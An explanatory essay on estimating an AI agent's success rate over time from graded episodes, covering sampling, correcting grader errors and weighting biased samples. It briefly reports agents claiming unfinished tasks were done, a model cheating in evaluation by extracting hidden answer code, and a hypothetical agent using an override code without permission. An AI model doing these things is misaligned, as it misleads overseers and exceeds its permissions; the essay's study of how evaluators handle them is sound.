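# Assessing an AI agent's performance over time from graded episodes

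## Episodes, grades and what a record of them can estimate

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out work over several steps, using tools such as a database, a payment system or a web browser, with little human direction between steps. Businesses now use agents to serve customers and handle money, and they check some of the finished work. Assessing an agent's performance over time means drawing conclusions about weeks or months of work from the part that a person or program has checked. Most of the methods are older than AI agents and come from survey sampling; educational testing, where examiners have long had to deal with strict and lenient markers; and reliability engineering, which studies how often systems fail in use.

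Evaluation practice varies among companies. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark that draws its tasks from companies' production requirements, includes a survey of 27 firms that make AI products. In the survey, 63% of firms had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. These percentages are rough because the sample is small.

### The refund agent

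The example used throughout is invented. A shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the shop's policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to an employee. It handles 2,000 requests a week for 12 weeks, 24,000 in all.

Each request starts an episode, which is one complete piece of work by the agent, from request to final outcome. The outcome is what actually happened, which can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome there is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, it is whether the right customer received the right sum.

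A grader, which can be a person, a program or a language model, gives each episode a grade. The grade is either pass/fail or a score, sometimes with a severity class. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams building agents most often use human review, followed by language models as judges. Many teams combine these methods. In a refund example from Anthropic's guide, a program checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, another check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, and a language model judges whether the reply showed empathy. The team must then choose how to combine the results. A correct refund with a curt message fails if every part has to pass, but it may pass if the rule is that a weighted total must reach a threshold.

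The shop in the example picks 100 episodes at random each week and grades each one pass or fail. After 12 weeks it has 1,200 grades, covering 5% of the work. Graders make mistakes, but the example assumes for now that every grade is correct.

The configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, memory and settings that the agent uses. The task mix is the proportion of each kind of request. In this example, 80% of requests are simple (such as an unopened item with a clear receipt) and 20% are complex (such as a partial return on an order with a discount). The agent truly succeeds on 95% of the simple requests and 70% of the complex ones, so its overall success rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90. A real shop would not know these figures, but the example specifies them so that readers can compare an estimate with the true value.

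### Test sets and samples of live work

Grades can come from a sample of live work, as the shop's do, or from a fixed test set, which is a list of tasks with known right answers that the team runs repeatedly. The same agent can have quite different scores on the two. Suppose the shop's engineers write 50 test requests and make half of them complex, because the agent fails more often on complex requests. If those requests are typical of their kind, the agent will average 82.5% on the test set while it succeeds on 90% of live requests, and both numbers are correct. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the broader population of similar questions.

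Customers cannot change a fixed test set, so if the score falls, the cause lies in the agent, the test environment or the grader. Anthropic recommends a regression suite of tasks that the agent already handles and should pass nearly every time, so that any decline is a warning. A test set also allows many attempts at one task, whereas a live customer normally makes a request once. However, a test set covers only the tasks somebody thought to include. Live work brings the requests customers actually make, in their actual proportions, but nobody has written down the right answers beforehand, so grading is harder. Claims about months of service concern live work, so a random sample of that work is the natural basis for them.

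### Probability, average and variance

Each graded episode counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the shop draws one of a week's 2,000 episodes at random, the probability that it is a success is 0.90, the share of that week's episodes that truly succeed. The average of the 100 grades estimates that share. It will seldom be exactly 0.90, because chance decides which episodes are in the sample.

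Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely such results spread. For a grade that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.09. Grades are independent if the result of one gives no information about another, and the average of n independent grades has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the score. For the average of 100 grades it is 0.03, and for 1,200 it is about 0.009. The weekly score will therefore often be two or three percentage points away from 90% even when the agent has not changed.

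### Five quantities in one question

A manager who asks how good the refund agent is could mean at least five things. In the table, pₜ is the share of episodes in week t that truly succeed, and Nₜ is the number of episodes in that week.

| Question | Quantity to estimate | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| How well did it do over the period? | Average success rate, with each week counting by its volume | (N₁p₁ + … + N₁₂p₁₂) / (N₁ + … + N₁₂) |
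| How well is it doing now? | Success rate in the latest week, or under the configuration now in use | p₁₂ |
| Will it succeed every time on this task? | Probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, known as pass^k | qᵏ, where q is the chance of success on one attempt at that task |
| Is it getting better or worse? | Change over the period, or average change per week | p₁₂ − p₁, or the slope b in pₜ = a + bt |
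| How often does it do serious harm? | Severe failures per unit of work | λ = S/E, with S severe failures over exposure E |

A severe failure is one that causes large or irreversible harm, such as paying a refund into a stranger's bank account. Exposure is the amount of work, measured in episodes, hours or actions, over which one counts failures.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have different present rates. The refund agent succeeds 90% of the time in every week. A rival that starts at 95% and declines evenly to 85% also averages 90% over the 12 weeks, but a shop deciding whether to leave it running next week should go by the 85%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average success also doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, or a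 harmless formatting error from the deletion of files.

The 1,200 grades support some of the five estimates better than others. All of the grades help estimate the average, but only the last 100 come from the current week. They provide no direct evidence about repeated success, because each live request appears only once.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reports the same divergence in a real record of 2,611 graded job interviews by a voice-and-video agent from March to August 2026. The agent conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, its general quality index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. Critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the picture, rose from 2.8% of interviews to a peak of 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Comparing only the first and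 last figures would suggest a slight improvement and miss the rise in spring. The firm's own summary showed a critical-failure rate of zero for the final batch, but that batch held only 35 recordings. At a true rate of 2.5%, a batch of that size contains no critical failure about 40% of the time.

### What a claim of reliability has to state

International standards define reliability as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specified period, a definition quoted in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. In their account, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim is meant to hold) and documented evidence, all for a stated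 period, and a reliability figure is meaningless if any of these is missing.

An agent's measured success rate depends partly on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues count unauthorized actions and privacy breaches as failures even when the result is correct, so a correct refund paid without an identity check would fail. They count it as a success when an agent recognizes that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a human. Suppose the refund agent rightly hands 60 of its 2,000 weekly cases to employees. Counting those cases as failures rather than successes would lower its measured success rate by three percentage points, even though its behavior is the same.

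The envelope matters for a similar reason. The 90% success rate holds for the shop's present mix of requests. If 60% of requests were simple and 40% complex, the same agent would succeed 85% of the time. The period matters because the rival agent's owner could truthfully claim 95% by quoting only the first week.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical formula, the probability of operation without failure, can yet apply to agents. An agent may reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers didn't list, so there is no fixed distribution of demands over which to compute a failure rate. Its environment also keeps changing. For now, they propose working measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their objection is strong for an agent that works on the open web. It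 is weaker for the refund agent, because its owner can define failure and take a random sample of actual requests instead of listing them in advance. But the sample covers only the past 12 weeks. If the shop starts selling furniture in the spring, the sample will no longer represent the requests the agent receives.

### Counts and rates

People often report failures as counts. Dividing a count by exposure, such as miles driven, gives a rate, and this can reverse a ranking. Pan and colleagues use California's records of disengagements in self-driving tests from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode and need not involve a crash. Waymo had 224 disengagements, almost four times Zoox's 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and Zoox's rate was about seven times higher, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo.

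Trends have the same problem. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied nearly doubled its volume between March and September 2026. If the number of complaints had stayed constant, the complaint rate would have fallen by almost half.

The exposure must also match how the failures were found. If the shop finds three severe failures among its 1,200 graded episodes, the exposure is 1,200. Dividing by all 24,000 episodes would make the estimated failure rate 20 times too low. If the three came from customer complaints, the exposure is 24,000, but the result is a rate of complaints about severe failures, and some victims never complain. Most collections of AI incident reports don't record exposure at all, so Pan and colleagues use the reports to classify causes, not to compute rates.

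### The same agent after 12 weeks

Using any of these quantities assumes that the agent stays the same, but in twelve weeks a shop could rewrite the agent's instructions, add a tool and change the underlying model. Pan and colleagues set a strict rule that measured results must come from the exact configuration in use. They say the owner should document any change and retest the affected parts, because the older evidence may no longer be valid.

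Other writers define an agent by what lasts through the changes. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, divide a deployed agent into a persistent part (its identity, memory and a "body" of actions and procedures) and a replaceable part (the model, the surrounding software and the device). This division suits questions about whether an agent keeps its commitments, but it is awkward for questions about success rates, because a new model leaves the agent "the same" and may well alter its performance more than anything else would. Their experiments also compared separately started agents and did not follow one agent through a change of model. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines identity by the attributes that stay constant, or nearly constant, over some interval. One could treat the success rate as such an attribute, but that would be circular, because the shop would need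 to know that the rate had held steady before it could pool the grades that are supposed to show it.

Recording which version of the system earned each grade is more useful here. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) separates each component's lasting identity from its successive revisions, which cannot be changed once created. A "release baseline" lists the exact revisions that made up the system at a given moment. If the shop labels every grade with the baseline in force, it can ask both about the refund service's average over the 12 weeks, whatever revisions were running, and about the current baseline's present rate.

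The labels have limits. An agent that saves notes after each episode has a slightly different memory every time, so under the strictest reading no two episodes would share a configuration. Pan and colleagues ask only that conditions remain "materially unchanged", so the shop must decide what is material, preferably before it looks at the grades. A vendor can also update the model it serves without changing the name, as Zhang and Esposito note, so the customer's log may show no change on the day the agent changed.

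Suppose the shop does know of a change, because it switches to a new model at the start of week 9. The 12-week average still uses 1,200 grades, but only 400 of them come from the agent now answering customers. How useful the other 800 are as evidence about that agent depends on how similar the two configurations are.

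## How errors in single grades affect the total

The figures so far assume that every grade is correct. When some are wrong, the effect on a 12-week total depends on whether the errors cancel out.

For example, two employees, Anna and Ben, score the refund agent's replies from 0 to 10. Anna makes random errors, scoring some replies too high and others too low with no pattern. If the standard deviation of her errors is 1 point, they typically shift the average of 100 scores by about 0.1 points and the average of 1,200 scores by about 0.03. Ben makes a systematic error by taking a point off every reply with an informal tone, although the shop doesn't object to informality. If half the replies are informal, his average is half a point too low, whether he scores 100 episodes or 1,200.

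Random errors do more harm when grades are pass/fail, because an error can only turn a success into a fail or a failure into a pass. Suppose a grader presses the wrong key 5% of the time, at random. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will then score about 86%, however many episodes are graded, because the slips turn 4.5% of all episodes from pass to fail and only 0.5% from fail to pass.

Language models used as graders also make systematic errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claimed to have finished a task when the system's state showed they had not. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, model judges appeared to rely on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. Such a judge would pass an agent that confidently reported a refund it had never issued. Programs that inspect the system directly can do better.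 In *OpenComputer* (2026), a hard-coded checker matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, and a language model matched them on 95.

### The grader's two error rates

A pass/fail grader has a true-pass rate, q₁, which is the share of real successes it passes (sensitivity), and a true-fail rate, q₀, which is the share of real failures it fails (specificity). Suppose the shop's grader is a language model with a true-pass rate of 97% and a true-fail rate of 80%, and it grades all 24,000 episodes. It wrongly fails about 648 of the 21,600 real successes and wrongly passes about 480 of the 2,400 real failures. The measured success rate is therefore 89.3% (21,432 passes), while the true success rate is 90%.

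With θ for the true success rate and p for the rate that the grader reports on average, the same calculation is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.893.

The error is only 0.7 points because the two kinds of mistake nearly balance at this success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point of exact balance as (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is about 87% for this grader. The grader understates success rates above that point and overstates those below it. On complex requests, where the refund agent truly succeeds 70% of the time, the measured rate is 73.9%. On simple ones, it is 93.2% instead of 95%. The real gap of 25 points between the two kinds of request therefore shrinks to about 19, and any measured improvement or decline shrinks in the same proportion.

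The correction comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the shop this is (0.893 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.693/0.77 = 0.90. The denominator is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, in which case the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

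Overall agreement with the truth is a poor substitute for the two rates. This grader agrees with the truth on 95.3% of episodes, but a grader that passed every episode would still agree on 90%.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The shop needs human graders to measure q₁ and q₀. Suppose the model grades the shop's 1,200 sampled episodes, and an expert also grades 200 of them chosen at random. For now, treat the expert's verdicts as the truth. She finds 180 successes and 20 failures. The model passed 175 of the successes and failed 16 of the failures, so the shop estimates q₁ at 97.2% and q₀ at 80%.

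The second estimate, the true-fail rate, is based on 20 episodes. Its 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time, runs from roughly 58% to 92%. The corrected success rate would be 86% if the true-fail rate were 58%, and 91% if it were 92%. Reporting the corrected rate without this uncertainty would overstate its precision.

Lee and colleagues build the uncertainty into the variance of the corrected estimate:

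Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of episodes with only a model grade, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of real failures and real successes that the expert found. The first term shrinks as the model grades more episodes, but the other two shrink only as the expert grades more. Dividing by J squared increases all three, so a weak grader makes the estimate much less certain.

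With the other 1,000 episodes graded by the model alone, the shop's corrected estimate is 89.7%, plus or minus 4.4 points. The expert's 200 grades alone give 90%, plus or minus 4.2, so the shop would have done slightly better to ignore the model. If the model graded all 24,000 episodes, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be more precise, at plus or minus 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven language models judging which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Even with unlimited model grades, human grading alone had lower variance for all seven. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected model grades were better.

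The expert must not choose which episodes to recheck based on the model's verdict. If she rechecks only those the model graded as failures, she will never find a false pass. She may include extra episodes already known to be failures, because q₀ and q₁ are measured separately within failures and successes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan-Gladen uses the expert's 200 grades only to measure the model's mistakes. It makes no use of the fact that 180 of those episodes were successes, which is itself evidence about the agent. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data in general, does use it. For an average, the method has four steps:

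1. Average the model's grades on the episodes that the expert did not see. If the model passes 893 of the 1,000, this is 89.3%.
2. On the expert's 200 episodes, subtract the model's average from the expert's. The model passed 175 successes and wrongly passed 4 failures, 179 in all, against the expert's 180. The difference is 1/200, or 0.5 points.
3. Add the difference to the first average. The estimate is 89.8%.
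4. Calculate the interval as ±1.96√(σ²ᵈ/200 + σ²ᶠ/1,000), where σ²ᵈ is the variance of the differences between expert and model, and σ²ᶠ is the variance of the model's grades. This gives plus or minus 3.5 points.

The expert and the model disagreed on only 9 of 200 episodes, so the differences between their grades vary less than the grades do. This makes the interval narrower than one based on the expert's grades alone. The calculation does not use the error rates directly, but σ²ᵈ, the variance of the differences, accounts for the uncertainty in those rates.

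This version gives the model's grades full weight before correcting them. *PPI++* (2023) adds a number λ that sets the weight given to those grades. At λ = 0 the estimate is the expert's average alone, and at λ = 1 it is close to the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's grades are biased. The team can therefore choose the value that gives the narrowest interval, which is about 0.6 for the shop.

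| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's 200 grades alone | 90.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 89.7% | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 89.8% | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 89.9% | ±3.0 points |

Having the model grade all 24,000 episodes would narrow the last interval only to 2.8 points, because the 200 expert grades limit the precision. Unlimited model grades can reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the model's grades and the expert's. For the shop, the correlation is about 0.75, so the variance can fall by a little over half. The correlation can be far lower. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbot replies, but the correlation was only 0.18, so even unlimited model grades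 would reduce the variance by about 3%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the grader is imperfect. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using human labels for 10% of the votes. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true value about 90% of the time. Rogan-Gladen's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 100%. In some comparisons, the intervals that weren't corrected for grading errors never contained the true value.

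*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions these results depend on. The episodes the expert grades must come from the same population as the rest, so she cannot simply grade the ones customers complained about. The grader's instructions must not have been tuned on those same 200 episodes, because the grader would then look more accurate than it is and the interval would be too narrow. The grader also needs enough information to grade every episode, including those with long or damaged logs. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying the method to AI evaluation also assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people label. A manager who sends extra episodes to the expert after a bad day breaks that assumption and needs one of the newer variants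 of the method.

### Using old corrections on new work

Expert grading is expensive, so a team will want to measure its grader once and reuse the result. If it does, the two methods fail in different circumstances.

Suppose the agent's success rate falls to 70% in week 13 while the grader's error rates stay the same. The grading model passes 73.9% of episodes. Rogan-Gladen, using the old error rates, corrects this to about 70%. Prediction-powered inference adds the old difference of half a point and gives 74.4%, because that difference was right only when the agent succeeded 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

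However, their argument assumes that the error rates stay constant, and a new agent may make mistakes that are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the error rates differed between two models. On a set of biology exam questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. Mistral Large graded both models, and was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval entirely below zero. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with fresh labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

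The lesson also applies to the shop that switches models in week 9, even though exam answers are not agent episodes. The shop should have the expert grade a new random batch from the new configuration before comparing it with the old one. If it can't, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a more cautious method that sets limits on the grader's error rates instead of treating them as known. The shop also needs new expert grades if the grader changes, even when the agent hasn't.

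Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a figure is corrected, by which method and with how many human labels, and give both error rates with their intervals. The shop's report would list a pass rate of 89.3% uncorrected and 89.8% (plus or minus 3.5 points) after prediction-powered correction with 200 expert grades. It would also list the grader's true-pass rate of 175 out of 180 and its lower true-fail rate of 16 out of 20.

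### Flags for severe failures

A grader that is good enough for the average can be close to useless for counting rare events. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is a severe failure, and a separate check flags 80% of severe failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of all other episodes. The 24,000 episodes contain 24 severe failures, of which the check flags about 19. It also flags 1% of the other 23,976, or about 240. Only 19 of the 259 flags, about 7%, are real. In general, the share of flags that are real (their precision) is

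πs / [πs + (1 − π)f],

where π is the severe-failure rate, s the share the check catches and f the false-alarm rate. This is Bayes' rule. The false alarms swamp the real cases because there are 999 harmless episodes for every severe failure. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%.

*E-valuator* (2025) describes a method for keeping an agent monitor's false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. This is useful, but even with a limit of 1%, 93% of the monitor's flags could be wrong.

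Treating the flags as a count would put the severe-failure rate at 1.08%, almost 11 times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction works in principle, but it subtracts a false-alarm rate ten times the severe-failure rate. If the shop believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is 1%, the corrected estimate is 2.3 severe failures per 1,000 episodes, more than double the true rate. If the shop believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, experts would have to check about 38,000 harmless episodes, more than the agent handled in the 12 weeks.

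The check is still useful for choosing which episodes people review. An expert who reads the 259 flagged episodes instead of all 24,000 will find about 19 of the 24 severe failures. She will miss about 5, so her count will also be too low, and setting an upper limit on the true rate requires other methods.

### When the expert's standard differs from the test

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared an automated grader with software maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code and whose judgment the grader stands in for. The grader is part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, and it accepts an agent's code change if the change passes a set of tests. METR had four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet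 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written the changes.

The main analysis used changes that had passed the tests and counted those that had failed as rejected. A small check supported this shortcut. Maintainers looked at failing changes on 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one. Almost all of the tests' errors therefore came from passing bad work, so they didn't cancel out.

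METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided their acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68. After this adjustment, the automated pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

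Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a grader that passes 68% of good work and never passes bad work. If the maintainers sometimes accepted bad changes, the true gap would be wider than 24 points. The 68% is also uncertain. It is based on 47 changes, which gives an interval of about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the gap exists because maintainers and tests apply different criteria for success. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code didn't solve the issue or broke something else, and others because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor could, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of passing review. The study gives strong evidence of the gap's size for these models and this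 benchmark, but much weaker evidence that the gap was growing. That trend largely disappeared when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

The 68% is a problem for every method above, because they all treat the expert's grade as the truth. Other agent studies have had similar problems. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rejected 8 of 30 runs that earlier human annotators had marked as successful. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had two language models sort 150 runs into categories such as real failure, grader's mistake and broken task. The models disagreed on 74 runs, and a person had to review them all. If the refund shop's expert is too lenient, prediction-powered inference will correct the model to her lenient standard.

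### How to score cheating

The definition of failure matters again when an agent cheats. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

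| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three figures come from the same attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Under the most generous rule, it would be far ahead of Opus. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks without cheating as it did on the rest, so it isn't neutral. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

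The spread is so wide because a time horizon comes from a curve fitted to success rates across tasks of different lengths, and a few long tasks can change it a lot. An ordinary average changes less. Suppose the refund agent paid the right sum in 60 of its 1,080 graded successes by using an employee's override code without permission. The success rate would be 90% if the shop passed those episodes, 85% if it failed them and 89.5% if it excluded them. The shop should choose the rule before it sees which one gives the agent a better score, and publish the number of episodes affected so that others can apply a different rule.

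## Which episodes count, and for how much

The averages so far give every graded episode the same weight. A weighted mean lets some episodes count for more than others:

(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where yᵢ is the grade of episode i (1 or 0) and wᵢ is its weight. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so doubling all of them changes nothing. The refund shop may need unequal weights because it graded some kinds of episode more often than others, because its mix of requests has changed, or because it wants to know how the agent is doing now. It could also weight failures by the harm they cause, which is a separate problem about rare events.

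Unequal weights usually cost precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent, equally weighted episodes that would carry the same information:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

With equal weights this is simply n. If a few episodes hold most of the weight, it can be far smaller.

### Grading complaints more often than other episodes

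Suppose that in one week the shop's reviewer grades all 40 episodes that drew a complaint, and 24 fail. She also grades a random 60 of the other 1,960 episodes, and 5 fail. The raw pass rate is 71%, but episodes with complaints make up 40% of the episodes she graded and only 2% of the agent's work that week.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving each graded episode a weight of 1/rᵢ, where rᵢ is the chance that the reviewer would grade it. She was certain to grade every complaint, so each has a weight of 1. Each of the other episodes had a 60/1,960 chance, so each one she graded has a weight of about 32.7 and represents itself and about 32 ungraded episodes. The estimated number of successes is 16 × 1 + 55 × 32.7, or about 1,813 out of 2,000 (90.6%).

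Customers complain because the agent failed, so the sample depends heavily on the outcome. Weighting still works, because the shop knows who complained and chose at random among the rest. It also handles changes in volume. If the agent gets 4,000 requests in a holiday week and the shop still grades 100 at random, each grade represents 40 episodes instead of the usual 20 and should count double in the 12-week average.

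Kish's formula gives the 100 grades an effective sample size of about 62. That slightly overstates the loss of precision here, because episodes without a complaint seldom fail, so their grades vary less. The estimate's standard deviation is about 3.5 points, compared with 3 for 100 episodes drawn at random. But the reviewer has seen 29 failures instead of about 10, which helps if she wants to find out what goes wrong.

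The weights can change other conclusions even more. Of the 29 failures she saw, only 5 (17%) came without a complaint, but after weighting, the share is 87%. Without the weights, the shop would wrongly conclude that customers report most failures.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, where a model screens content and either passes an item or sends it to human reviewers. Reviewers label escalated items by default but see passed items mainly through audits, so without weights, the items that the model wrongly passed would hardly show up in its miss rate. Pinterest's team logs each item's audit probability, weights the item by the inverse of that probability, caps extreme weights and reports the unweighted figure as a check.

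The cap is there because small probabilities make these estimates unstable, a weakness that *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) describes as well known. If the shop's reviewer graded only 4 of the 1,960 episodes without complaints, each would represent 490 episodes, including itself, and a single failure would move the weekly score by 24.5 points. But capping can also skew the estimate. With a cap of 10 on the original weights, the shop's estimate would be 88.4%, because the complaints would again count for too much.

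### When nobody knows the chance of a grade

A team that didn't record how it chose its episodes has to estimate each episode's chance of selection afterwards, usually from features such as the type of request. The correction can only remove bias that those features capture. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) concerns tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The score was 50.7% over all problems but about 58% on the problems the model answered correctly. Weighting the correct ones by an estimated chance of selection, based on the number of steps in the problem, gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the gap. A more flexible version removed 34%. The weighted sample had an effective size of 472, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, but that figure doesn't include the remaining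 bias of 5.7 points.

Customer ratings are harder still to correct. Suppose the shop replaces its reviewer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and customers rate 5% of successes and 30% of failures. In a normal week, the shop gets 90 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 60%. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance of seeing a grade depends on the grade itself. Weighting by type of request barely helps. Simple requests score 76% and complex ones 28%, which average to 66% when weighted by their true proportions.

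Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated user feedback on chatbot replies that GPT-4 had already scored, treating its scores as the truth. By those scores, 62.5% of replies were good, but dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones on the same topic. The unweighted estimate was 26%, and inverse-probability weighting by topic raised it only to 38%. When only topic affected who responded, the same weighting came within 0.2 percentage points of the truth.

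More ratings don't solve this, because the same counts can come from very different success rates. The shop's 90 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down fit an agent that succeeds 90% of the time if customers rate 5% of successes and 30% of failures, but they fit one that succeeds 50% of the time equally well if customers rate 9% of successes and 6% of failures. Morandi and Viswanathan add assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. With these assumptions, they estimated a success rate of 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repeated simulations, the interval always contained the true rate but was typically about 40 points wide.

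Even that result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the assumed response rate for satisfied users centred on 7%, the same average the simulation used. Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can read the necessary figures off any feedback channel, but a dashboard shows thumbs-up per conversation. Converting that into thumbs-up per satisfied customer requires the success rate, which is what the shop wants to know.

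An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 makes the size of the problem clear. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out its three components, whose product is the error of an unweighted average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between having a rating and being a success, f is the share of episodes with a rating, and σ is the standard deviation of the true grades. For the shop, the formula gives −0.285 × 3.51 × 0.3, or −30 points. It includes the share of episodes with a rating but not the number of ratings. After 12 weeks, the shop would have 1,800 ratings and a conventional interval of 60% ± 2.3 points, even though the true rate was 90%.

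Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of 1,800, because all the weights are equal and the formula ignores selection bias. Meng's version is the size of a random sample that would have the same mean squared error, which for these ratings is one episode.

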